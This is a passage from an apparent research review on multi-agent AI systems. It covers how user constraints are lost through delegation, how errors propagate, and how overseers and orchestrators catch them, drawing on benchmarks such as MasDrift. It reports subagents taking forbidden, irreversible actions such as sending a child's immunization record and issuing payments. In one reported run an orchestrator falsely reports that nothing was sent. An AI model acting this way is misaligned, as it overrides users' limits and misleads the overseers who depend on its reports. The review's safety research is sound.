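The second premise is that the user's constraints reach the agents that act. If the handoff to the banking subagent omits the approval rule, the bank won't point out the omission, because its portal checks the login and has no record of the manager's instructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem, in which an action can, after several handoffs, have valid credentials but no remaining connection to what the user authorized.

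Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, use the term constraint drift for a constraint's loss of "operational force" in the course of a run. By their definition, a constraint has force as long as four conditions hold:

1. It is available at the point of action. The banking subagent has "pay nothing before I approve" in its context when it opens the portal.
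2. It is attached to the authority under which the agent acts. Permission to enter payments comes with the limit, and so cannot quietly become permission to release them.
3. Someone can check the action's real effect against it. Clicking "complete batch" counts as paying if it moves money.
4. An investigator can reconstruct afterwards why the system allowed the action, for instance from a record of the manager's approval.

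In constraint drift, the user asks for the right thing and states the limit clearly, but the limit stops constraining what the agents do. This can happen without an attacker, unlike prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an agent reads, such as a hidden request for immediate payment in an invoice. Drift also differs from a badly chosen goal, such as rewarding agents for every invoice they close, which may itself lead them to pay early.

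Most of the experiments below test the first condition, because researchers can read a handoff and see whether the constraint is in it.

### Control loss in organizations

*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) argues that firms cannot grow indefinitely because managers lose control as instructions and information pass through more levels. Williamson's argument, quoted at length in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015), draws on experiments by Bartlett. In one, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's version, and the final drawing was a recognizable cat. People who retold stories in this way were often satisfied that they had kept everything important. Williamson held that control loss occurs even when subordinates fully share their superiors'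 objectives, so the theory might apply to well-meaning AI agents.

In the model, *a* is the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If *a* is the same at every level, and nothing that is lost ever comes back, the fraction left after *n* handoffs is

A = aⁿ.

(Williamson counts the top as a level, so his own exponent is one less than the number of levels.) A constraint either survives a handoff or doesn't, so *a* can stand here for the chance that it survives. If that chance is 95%, the constraint reaches 95% of subagents one layer down, 90% two layers down and 86% three layers down, which is Claude Code's default maximum depth.

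The model also shows a trade-off between deep trees and wide ones. An orchestrator that needs 64 leaves can reach them in two handoffs if every delegating agent has eight subagents, or in six if every one has two. If each handoff preserves the constraint 95% of the time, the constraint reaches 90% of leaves in the wide tree and 74% in the deep one. The deep tree might still be better, because an agent that writes two handoffs can take more care over each than one that writes eight. But each handoff would have to preserve the constraint 98.3% of the time to match the wide tree.

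Other economists, Calvo and Wellisz, disputed the theory. They argued that the loss depends on how superiors supervise, and that hierarchy need not limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when someone is checking. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this. Software allows a simpler exception, because a harness can copy the manager's sentence word for word into every subagent's context. For that sentence, *a* is then 1 at any depth. The model describes systems in which agents pass on the constraint in their own words.

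There is also some evidence that organizations pass down some kinds of control more reliably than others. In *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy*, which used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments, control over results passed through three levels with relatively little loss, while control over how people worked showed almost no consistency between levels. A constraint such as "Pay nothing before I approve" is a rule about how to work. The parallel is loose, because the survey covered management styles and did not track particular rules, but a similar pattern appears in AI agents.

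### Six hundred tasks with forbidden tools

The most direct test of premise 2 is *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 600 office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. In one task, nearly the same as the payment example, the user asks the agents to check pending vendor payments and prepare a batch for approval before anyone pays. The agents have the tools to do this, but also to issue the payments, email the vendors, change the payments' status and post them to the ledger, all of which the user has reserved for later.

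An average task has 4.3 required steps, 3.2 reserved actions and 11.4 available tools. Of the reserved actions, 99% are irreversible. The tasks involve no attacker or malicious document, so the only pressure on the agents is the ordinary tendency to finish a job.

Xu and colleagues ran the tasks under nine coordination conditions. In one, a single agent did everything. Three used networks of two, four or eight peers, any of which could hand work to any other. Three used trees in which each delegating agent had two subagents. These trees had one, two or three levels of delegating agents, for a total of 3, 7 or 15 agents. The last two conditions gave agents specialized roles, one in a four-peer network and the other in a tree with two levels of delegating agents. Five of the six model configurations each used a single model for every agent: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.7 Plus, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini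 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Sol. The sixth put Sol in charge of Nano.

The study's most relevant measures here are unauthorized actions and constraint loss. An unauthorized action is a call to a reserved tool that takes effect, and a fixed rule detects these calls from the log. Constraint loss means that an acting agent received the user's constraint in a weakened form or not at all. Detecting this takes judgment, so another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared the user's constraint with every handoff. The study also measured whether the agents completed all the required steps and whether sensitive information reached the wrong people.

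These are the averages for the five single-model configurations without any added defenses. (The study also tests two defenses that check tool calls before they run.)

| Arrangement | Tasks with an unauthorized action | Tasks completed | Tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.4% | 85.1% | 6 |
| Two peers | 0.8% | 87.0% | 10 |
| Eight peers | 0.6% | 85.7% | 10 |
| One-level tree | 2.7% | 93.9% | 15 |
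| Two-level tree | 11.7% | 98.1% | 33 |
| Three-level tree | 19.8% | 98.6% | 69 |

The rate of unauthorized actions across all the trees, including the one with specialized roles, was also 11.7%, compared with 0.7% for peer networks. The number of agents cannot explain the difference, since the three-level tree has eight leaves and the largest peer network has eight members. Trees did the work better than peer networks, but adding the third level raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, while the rate of unauthorized actions rose by eight points.

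One run shows how an action can violate the user's constraint despite the orchestrator's instructions. A clinic asked the agents to prepare a child's immunization record for a school and to send nothing until a nurse had reviewed it. The orchestrator, running Sol, told both of its subagents not to release anything to the school. One of them, running Nano, delegated to two leaves with empty messages, and both leaves sent the record. The other subagent stopped at a draft and asked the user. The orchestrator wrote in its final answer, "Nothing has been sent to Maplewood Elementary."

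### A strong orchestrator over weaker subagents

MasDrift suggests that using the best model as the orchestrator and cheaper ones below it can be worse than using the cheap model throughout. The averages for the four trees were as follows.

| Models | Constraint loss | Unauthorized actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sol throughout | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| Sol over Nano | 50.9% | 24.9% |
| Nano throughout | 1.7% | 9.4% |

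Sol often dropped the user's constraint when it restated the task. Sol subagents rarely did anything forbidden even without the constraint, but Nano subagents did. In one run, a doctor wanted a note drafted for signature before it went back to the referring physician. Sol's handoff of about 1,700 characters told the subagent to mark the note for signature but did not forbid sending it. Later handoffs also omitted the constraint, and three Nano subagents at the bottom of the hierarchy each sent the note to the referring physician, released it to the patient and filed it in an external record system.

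Xu and colleagues conclude that the same drift is harmless or harmful depending on which model acts, but something about the trees contributed to the violations too. Sol also led peer networks whose other members were all Nano, and the judge recorded constraint loss in 41% to 47% of those runs, about as often as in most of the trees. Yet unauthorized actions never exceeded 0.3% in those networks, so a weak model without the constraint was not enough to cause the violations.

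The prompts are one possible explanation, because they probably encouraged agents in trees to act more and the single agent to act less. Xu and colleagues told leaf agents to "use all relevant workspace tools implied by the packet", meaning the handoff, although they also told them to stay within its scope. They told delegating agents that, once all reports were in, they should call any tool that was still useful before finishing. They reminded the single agent that it was responsible for "staying within what the user asked for".

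Agents in trees also had far more opportunities to make reserved calls, because they made more tool calls overall. Reserved calls made up about 0.07% of all tool calls for single agents, 0.5% for one-level trees and 1.1% for both two-level and three-level trees. The increase in reserved calls from two to three levels therefore comes almost entirely from the larger number of tool calls. That larger number explains only part of the increase from one to two levels and of the gap between trees and single agents.

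Xu and colleagues acknowledge that depth varied with the number of handoffs and tool calls, so their results apply to whole arrangements and not to depth alone. The tasks are synthetic, in English and mostly office work, with no coding, and each combination of task, model and arrangement ran only once. Sol's percentages are all multiples of 0.5 and its count of constraint losses fits a total of 200 tasks, so it seems to have run on only 200 of the 600. Its 1.0% rate at three levels would then be two tasks.

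### Most recorded losses happen early

If *a* were constant, constraint loss would rise with depth. A tree with two subagents per delegating agent has 2 downward handoffs at one level and 14 at three. If constraints survived each handoff 95% of the time, the chance of at least one loss would be 10% at one level and 51% at three. The recorded loss rates for the five single-model configurations instead averaged 14.7% at one level, 10.4% at two and 12.9% at three. Sol accounts for most of those averages, but the rates for the other four models together were also fairly flat, at 2.6%, 3.7% and 3.6%.

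The losses also came earlier than the model predicts. With 14 handoffs and a constant 5% risk at each, the first handoff would account for about a tenth of first losses. It accounted for 71.9% in three-level trees and more than 80% in shallower ones. But most of these cases come from Sol-led systems, so the finding largely reflects how Sol delegates. For DeepSeek, the first handoff accounted for only 52.7% of first losses across all multi-agent arrangements.

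An experiment without subagents had similar results. When an agent's context fills up, the harness usually asks the model to summarize the work so far and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tracked whether three rules against cheating survived repeated compactions in a long programming task. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. The loss slowed after the first summary. At the initial rate, less than 2% of the rules would have survived ten rounds, but about a third did.

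The first paraphrase seems to be the most dangerous, perhaps because it replaces the user's own words, and because a rule that survives it is already in a form that models tend to keep. Restating instructions loses information even when everyone means well, as Williamson's model predicts, but the model's assumption of a constant rate of loss fits these agents poorly.

Salle and colleagues also found that, in real sessions between programmers and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The agent can reread its own files to find out what it has built, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which a summary omits the user's constraint and presents the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. An orchestrator on a long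 job can therefore lose a user's constraint before it writes any handoff.

Besides depth, the way agents are connected affects whether constraints survive. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) planted identifiers in messages and measured how far they travelled. Per handoff, an agent that merged several inputs dropped the identifier between 1.6 and 5 times as often as an agent in a simple chain. In many of these cases, only one of the inputs had contained it. An orchestrator that merges reports may therefore lose a warning that only one subagent gave. However, the models tested were small and mostly older, and an exact identifier is easier to lose than a rule that agents can reword.

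The same benchmark's "instruction decay" measure tests whether an agent keeps following a rule in its own prompt when other agents behave as if breaking it were normal. Mazumder and colleagues found that the agent broke the rule in 0.9% to 10.1% of its turns, depending on the model. Because the agent had the rule in its own prompt, this is evidence about how other agents influence its compliance, not about whether constraints are lost through delegation.

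### Violations without a recorded loss

In MasDrift's three-level trees, lost constraints can't have caused most of the unauthorized actions, because at most half of the runs with unauthorized actions could also have had constraint loss.

| Model | Unauthorized actions | Constraint loss | Share of violating runs with no recorded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 33.5% | 1.3% | at least 96% |
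| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.2% | 9.2% | at least 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.0% | 1.0% | at least 96% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 15.3% | 2.7% | at least 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.0% | 50.5% | unknown |

The values in the last column are calculated. Even if all of Qwen's recorded losses ended in violations, those runs would make up only 1.3 of the 33.5 percentage points. Xu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.26 between constraint loss and violations over 40 combinations of model and arrangement. Without Sol's eight combinations, the correlation is about +0.38, so constraint loss is loosely associated with violations in the other models.

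The judge probably didn't miss enough losses to explain the table. On 132 traces that people had labelled, it found 83% of the constraint losses, and 96% of those it reported were real. Correcting Qwen's 1.3% for similar error rates gives about 1.5%. To explain the table, the judge would have to have missed more than nine in ten of the losses in Qwen's violating runs. That would be surprising, though it could have done much worse on some models or kinds of handoff than on the labelled sample, which mixed them together.

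The study's counts for Qwen are inconsistent. A breakdown of where losses occurred lists 733, while the published rates imply about 55. But the extra losses appear to be in peer networks. For three-level trees, the breakdown lists only 541 losses across all six configurations, and the published rates imply that the two Sol-led configurations account for roughly 500 of those. That leaves about 40 for the other four models, which had nearly 600 violating runs between them.

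More likely, many agents acted while they still had the constraint, at least by the judge's standard. Some may not have been leaves, since delegating agents could also use tools while assembling the results, and the orchestrator had the user's full request in its context. The published tables do not separate their calls from the leaves' calls. The clearest test would be to check whether the agent that made each reserved call had the constraint, but MasDrift reports the two measures separately.

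An agent can also stop obeying a rule that is still in its context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tracked required and forbidden behaviour over long conversations. In a Mistral Large model, compliance with one prohibition fell from 73% at turn 5 to 20% at turn 25, while compliance with three requirements stayed at 93% or higher. Most of the other prohibitions held up much better, and Gemma 4 31B followed every rule in full through turn 20, so prohibitions do not always decay this way.

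### A constraint that is mentioned but no longer binds

A handoff can also mention a constraint without conveying that it is binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies office tasks in which some condition, such as a missing security approval, should stop an action. A reviewing agent first identifies the problem correctly, and the experiment then varies how the handoff presents it to the agent that will act. In one example, the handoff mentions the approval but calls it a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The acting agent acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway.

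Sun, Wang and colleagues describe the original condition with four fields: a stop label, the unmet requirement, the person who can resolve it and a safe alternative. No agent took the forbidden action when the handoff carried all four, but results were much worse when the handoff was altered.

| Type of handoff | Constraint no longer binding | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Original condition carried over | 0% | 0% |
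| Compressed, fixed format kept | 27.8% | 0% |
| Absorbed into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeatedly described as low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Responsibility deferred | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

The number of constraints a handoff disables is again a poor predictor of how many forbidden actions follow. Compression over several steps disabled more constraints than deferring responsibility, but led to about half as many forbidden actions. A vague message may leave an agent cautious, while one that assigns the problem to someone else gives it a reason to proceed. The researchers deliberately produced these handoffs and simulated some of the sequences within a single response, so the percentages are little guide to how often this happens in normal use.

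When damaged handoffs were left unrepaired, agents took the forbidden action in 81.2% of cases. Adding a statement of the unmet requirement lowered this only to 73.4%, whereas adding the stop label lowered it to zero. "The manager has not yet approved the batch" is therefore a poor substitute for "do not pay", because the banking subagent has to work out what that fact means for the payment. Sol's instruction to mark the doctor's note for signature had the same weakness.

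### What reading the handoffs would catch

An overseer who reads every handoff in a MasDrift run and stops the run whenever the constraint is missing does the judge's job in real time. With Qwen at three levels, an overseer as good as the judge would prevent at most 4% of the violating runs. With Sol throughout, the overseer would stop half of all runs to prevent violations in at most 1% of them, and would probably soon stop paying attention.

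The method has more promise when Sol leads Nano. At three levels, the constraint was lost in 67.5% of those runs and an unauthorized action occurred in 39.5%. Both must have happened in at least 7% of runs, so stopping every run that lost the constraint would prevent between 18% and 100% of the violations. The traces that Xu and colleagues describe suggest the share is well above 18%, but they chose those traces to illustrate the problem.

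An overseer who read only the orchestrator's transcript would catch less. They could still compare the user's request with the first handoff, where most of the recorded losses occur. But in the immunization case, the orchestrator included the prohibition in both of its handoffs, so an overseer approving delegations would have had no reason to object. The empty messages were one layer further down. An overseer relying on the final answer would have read that the record was still at the clinic.

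Constraints on information have the same problem. Li and colleagues replayed 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a privacy benchmark, and found leaks in the final output in 27.2% of runs and in messages between agents in 68.8%. Filtering the final output cut its leak rate to 2.9% but did not change the rate for messages between agents.

Empty handoffs should be easy to prevent, because a harness can refuse to deliver them. In MasDrift, the harness used whatever the delegating agent had just written as the handoff, so an agent that called the transfer tool without writing anything sent a blank message. It is harder to stop a careful 1,700-character handoff that includes a request for a signature but no instruction to wait for it. Xu and colleagues had given delegating agents a template with a heading for the user's limits. Such a heading gets an agent to write something about authorization,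 but the overseer still has to check that the agent wrote a prohibition.

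## How one agent's error reaches the final result

Even if every handoff is sound, the subagent that looks up bank details can copy an outdated account number from an old letter. According to premise 3, some agent corrects such a mistake before the end, or it becomes visible at the top. If neither happens, the mistake passes into other agents' work and into the final result, which is called error propagation.

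The simplest model of this leaves out correction altogether. If a run has *n* independent steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a single failure spoils the result, then the run succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ.

Suppose a subagent has a 99% chance of reading each of forty invoices correctly. The probability that it reads all forty correctly is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. The formula looks like Williamson's model of control loss, but the exponent here counts every step in the run rather than only the handoffs between the top and one agent, so a wide tree can be as likely to fail as a deep one.

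*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), which derives theorems about agent systems, adds an orchestrator that examines every subagent's output and detects each error with the same probability *d*. If the orchestrator also repairs what it detects, an invoice ends up wrong only when the subagent misreads it and the orchestrator misses the mistake:

P = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))ⁿ.

An orchestrator that catches 80% of the misreadings raises the chance of a correct batch from 67% to 92%.

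Redundancy can prevent even more errors. Suppose two subagents read every invoice separately, and the orchestrator holds any payment on which they disagree. A wrong amount gets through only if both make the same mistake. If their mistakes are independent, that happens in at most 1 in 10,000 invoices, and at least 99.6% of batches contain no wrong amount.

But agents often share errors. If both subagents run on the same model and misread the same smudged digit, the second reading won't catch the error. Shared causes also make pⁿ underestimate the chance that a whole batch is correct. If every misreading comes from a scanner fault that affects one batch in a hundred, 99% of batches are entirely correct, and the remaining 1% may be wrong throughout. The formula also treats all steps alike, but in the 95 failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined, faults tended to enter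 early, when more work remained.

### Following an error through a workflow

A better model would measure how each agent responds to an error and then combine those responses. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a five-step method called Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA).

1. The researchers run a workflow twice on the same question. The second run contains a deliberate error, such as a changed date, and is otherwise set up identically.
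2. A separate language model compares each agent's input in the two runs, and then its output. It scores the differences from 0 to 1 in four categories: factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to sources and irrelevance to the task.
3. From many such pairs, the researchers estimate each agent's input assembly, meaning how the inserted error and the changes in earlier agents' outputs combine into a change in this agent's input.
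4. They separately estimate the agent's response, meaning how much of the change in its input carries over to its output.
5. For a new question, they measure only the change at the point where the error enters. They calculate everything after that agent by agent, in the order in which the agents ran.

An agent that acts twice counts as two agents in this calculation, so any loop becomes a sequence. For example, an orchestrator that delegates work and later assembles the result appears once near the start and once at the end.

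With a single category of error, the calculation for agent *v* is

xᵥ = mᵥ (bᵥz + Σᵤ rᵥᵤxᵤ).

Here z is the change at the source, and xᵥ is the resulting change in the agent's output. The coefficient bᵥ is the share of the source error that enters the agent's input directly, and rᵥᵤ is the share that arrives through the output of an earlier agent *u*. The agent absorbs part of the error if its response mᵥ is below 1 and amplifies the error if mᵥ is above 1. The full version replaces these numbers with matrices, so it can represent, for example, a factual error in the input leading to an irrelevant output.

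In the payment example, let the old letter be an error of size 1, and suppose the bank-details subagent has a response of 0.8. It reports the account number to the orchestrator and also saves it in a spreadsheet. The orchestrator compares the report with last month's payments and has a response of 0.5. The banking subagent takes in the orchestrator's handoff in full but gives the spreadsheet half weight, and it corrects nothing itself. With these invented numbers, the changes in the three outputs are:

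- bank-details subagent: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- orchestrator: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4
- banking subagent: 1 × (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.8

The orchestrator halved the error it received, so an overseer reading its handoff would see a real improvement. But the final error is as large as the one in the original report, because half of it came through the spreadsheet, which bypassed the orchestrator. In general, each path from the source to the result contributes the product of the coefficients along it, and the total is the sum over all paths. An orchestrator can reduce only the contributions of paths that run through it.

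The arithmetic leaves out two things that matter for premise 3. It cannot show a second path reducing an error, because none of the coefficients can be negative. A real banking subagent might notice that the handoff and the spreadsheet give different account numbers, and stop. REPA also cannot represent a mistake that the orchestrator introduces by itself, because it predicts no change at the end when there is none at the source.

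### How well the predictions work

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used three Qwen models, with 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters, in six workflows: a sequence, parallel voting, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh.

The damage depended heavily on how many agents received the inserted error. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error went to every agent that used the shared input, but by only about 2 to 4 points when it went to one agent, presumably because the others still had the correct material. The smaller drop supports premise 3 for isolated mistakes. An old letter that one subagent opens is therefore less dangerous than an outdated supplier list that all of them consult.

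The small drop probably understates how often an isolated error got through. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the mesh answered 38% of the unaltered questions correctly and the feedback loop 34%, and an answer that is already wrong cannot lower the score. The averages also cover six workflows, most of which have no orchestrator. But the results give little sign that a hierarchy protects against a shared error. With the largest model, which was the most accurate to begin with, a shared error lowered accuracy by 21 to 33 points across the workflows.

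REPA ranked the test conditions by vulnerability much better than a direct regression, which predicts the final change from the initial one and ignores the steps between. The average Spearman's correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.84 for REPA and 0.47 for direct regression, where 1 means the rankings are identical. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.23 compared with 0.25. A developer could use REPA to find out which arrangement is more fragile, but not to estimate how much damage an error will do.

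The same pattern appears in ErrPropBench-10, a set of 1,500 questions from ten domains, including DNA, blockchain and the Roman Empire. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. On photosynthesis, REPA ranked conditions well (0.82), but its predicted sizes were off by 0.39 on average. The measurements behind the prediction tests also have a weakness, because the model that scored the differences received information about the inserted error, though with an instruction not to treat it as evidence.

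REPA can also trace a failure to its source. When the researchers disabled an agent in the 14-billion-parameter system, the method identified the right one 77% of the time. Picking the agent whose output had changed most was right 43% of the time, because an agent that receives bad input also produces changed output. But the method requires a fault-free run of the same task for comparison, which an overseer watching this month's payments doesn't have.

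In the last test, Yu and colleagues gave retrieved evidence only to the agent that REPA selected. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 points over the same workflows without retrieval, while token use rose by 16%. The questions were clean, with no inserted error, so the gain shows the value of well-placed evidence but is little guide to whether the method stops mistakes. Much of the gain came from having evidence at all. Giving the same evidence to every agent, instead of only the one REPA selected, raised accuracy by 2 points with the 9-billion-parameter model and lowered it by 4 points with the largest. REPA's main advantage was that it used only 55% to 60% as many tokens in those two cases.

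### With and without an orchestrator

The best evidence that an orchestrator can contain other agents' errors comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using mostly 2025 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All the systems had the same tools and task prompts and a matched token budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per trial.

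Two of the arrangements isolate the question fairly well. In the independent teams, three agents worked without communicating, and a final step combined their outputs. In the centralized teams, an orchestrator directed three subagents for up to five rounds and cross-checked their reasoning before combining it. These are each team's results on the first four benchmarks, as changes from the single agent's score.

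| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Independent team | Team with orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

The team with an orchestrator did better than the independent team on all four benchmarks, with an average success rate of 46.3% against 37.0%. It also did better when Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on the web-browsing benchmark. GPT-5.2 scored 48% with an orchestrator and 35% without one, Gemini 3 Flash scored 48% and 36%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 44% and 40%.

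This effect is substantial, but checking may not account for all of it. Teams with an orchestrator took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 11.4 for independent teams, so their agents also had more opportunity to build on one another's work. Teams can also get the benefit without an orchestrator, since teams of equals that debated their answers averaged 47.7%. The single agent averaged 46.6%, so outside financial analysis the orchestrator at best undid the harm of dividing the work.

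The study is better known for Kim and colleagues' finding that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, while an orchestrator held this to 4.4 times. In the trade press, The Decoder reported that without shared information errors "compound up to 17 times faster" than with a single agent. The single agent already failed on 53.4% of tasks, so no team could fail even twice as often, and the 17.2 figure cannot mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often.

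The figures are for what the study calls trace-level amplification, a measure of how coordination failures compound when agents interact, with the single agent set at 1. The researchers estimated it from the tokens in the runs' traces. The 17.2 for independent teams is hard to interpret, because the agents in those teams don't interact and the study records no coordination failures for them. The study also defines task-level amplification, which is a team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Calculated from the average success rates, this is 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for teams with an orchestrator.

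*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites the ratio of 17.2 to 4.4, about 3.9, alongside its theory of an orchestrator that detects errors at a fixed rate. If the ratio measured surviving errors, the orchestrator would be catching about 74% of all errors. The study's direct measurement of factual errors shows a much smaller reduction. Teams whose agents checked one another's work, with or without an orchestrator, made 22.7% fewer factual errors than the single agent, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where structured numbers are easier to verify. Independent teams made 4.6% more. A reduction of about a quarter is useful, but it would leave most wrong account numbers in place.

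The statistical analysis adds little support for the larger figures. In the first 180 configurations, trace-level amplification seemed to do more harm on tasks with many tools, but in the full set of 260 that effect was no longer significant (p = 0.33). The analysis also assigned each arrangement one amplification value for all benchmarks, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of amplification from the effects of other differences between the arrangements.

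### Which errors stop at the orchestrator

An orchestrator absorbs some kinds of error much better than others. Kim and colleagues sorted the errors in their runs into four categories.

| Type of error | Single agent | Independent team | Team with orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% |
| Omitted context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% |
| Numerical drift | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% |
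| Coordination failure | none | 0% | 1.8% |

The largest reductions are in contradictions and in omitted context, where an agent fails to use something established earlier. An orchestrator is well placed to notice both because it can compare reports with each other and with the original request. For example, if the invoice subagent names a supplier that is missing from the list of bank details, the orchestrator can notice the gap by comparing the two reports.

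Numerical drift, the accumulation of rounding and conversion mistakes, fell much less. The published reduction of 24% is measured from about the top of the single agent's range, and would be 12% if measured from the bottom. A total that is slightly wrong because a subagent used last week's exchange rate looks like any other total. Unless the orchestrator repeats the calculation or has a second figure to compare, it will probably pass the mistake on.

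Experiments with single agents show a similar divide between obvious and hidden errors. *AgentCheck* (2026) alters the responses agents receive from their tools. Across five agent configurations, agents passed about 92% of the tests in which a tool failed to execute properly, but only about 48% of those in which the tool returned bad data. An orchestrator that receives a plausible but false report is in the same position as an agent whose tool returns bad data.

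An orchestrator that doubts a report won't necessarily correct the error by asking the agent again. *OrchestraBench* (2026) inserted failures into a chain of dependent calculations run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent recovered every time a tool broke, by doing the arithmetic by hand, but only 30% of the time when a delegation was ambiguous. Retrying without resolving the ambiguity reproduced the error and delayed its discovery. The rates depend on the setting. When the same calculations were presented as a loan-approval process, recovery from ambiguous delegations rose to 40% and recovery from broken tools fell to 70%. The orchestrator should therefore change the handoff or consult another source before repeating the request.

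A more capable orchestrator may not make up for weak subagents either. Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models from the same company on the web-browsing benchmark. For all three companies, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong subagents scored higher than teams with the roles reversed: 21% against 19% for OpenAI, 42% against 37% for Anthropic and 23% against 18% for Google. With 100 tasks, each gap is small enough to be chance, but all three favor the teams with strong subagents. If strong orchestrators reliably caught their subagents' mistakes, the opposite result would be more likely.

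Whether an orchestrator catches an error depends on what it can check as well as how capable it is. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a system in which a worker agent converts programs from one language to another and reports a status such as "done" or "blocked". Whatever the worker reports, a separate mechanism determines whether the program meets the objective. If this check is reliable, it can expose a silent error that comparing reports would not reveal.

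An orchestrator also creates errors of its own. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, affected 1.8% of runs with an orchestrator, and 12.4% when the subagents could also message one another directly. The Minecraft results suggest that a poor division of labour does far more harm. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. The orchestrator assigned one subagent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary and used up tokens that the team needed for planning.

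An orchestrator can also introduce an error by distorting a handoff, as when GPT-5 told its subagent that a novel was a film. An overseer can look for distorted handoffs and poor divisions of labour in the orchestrator's transcript, but a subagent's error, such as using last week's exchange rate, may appear only in the subagent's transcript.

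## Whether anyone acts on the signs of an error

Premise 4 is that the orchestrator or the overseer acts on visible signs of an error. In the runs that Pitre and colleagues examined, agents often did not use an available correction, but most of the groups of agents had no orchestrator. Complete traces of failed runs are better evidence, and two public collections contain many.

### Two collections of failures

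*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) draws on 1,642 traces from seven systems: AG2, AppWorld, ChatDev, HyperAgent, Magentic-One, MetaGPT and OpenManus. They ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, all models from early 2025 or before. The paper sorts the failures into 14 modes, which make up its Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

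| Category | Share of failures | Modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role specification (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
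| Verification | 23.5% | Incorrect verification (9.1%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Nearly a quarter of the failures concern verification, and Cemri and colleagues found that agents assigned to check the work often did so superficially. Ignoring another agent's input seems rare, but that label covers messages between agents, so it would not include cases where an agent overlooks something on a web page it opened.

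OpenAI's o1 model assigned the labels. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Three human annotators agreed more closely with each other (0.88), but that figure comes from only 15 traces.

The other collection, Who&When, also marks where each run went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) gathered 184 failed attempts at questions that mostly require web research. Magentic-One produced 58, and the other 126 came from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team of agents for each question and ran on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Three human experts labelled each run with the agent responsible and the decisive step.

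The definition of "decisive" is counterfactual. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ be the same run with agent *i*'s mistake at step *t* corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If several mistakes qualify, the label goes to the earliest.

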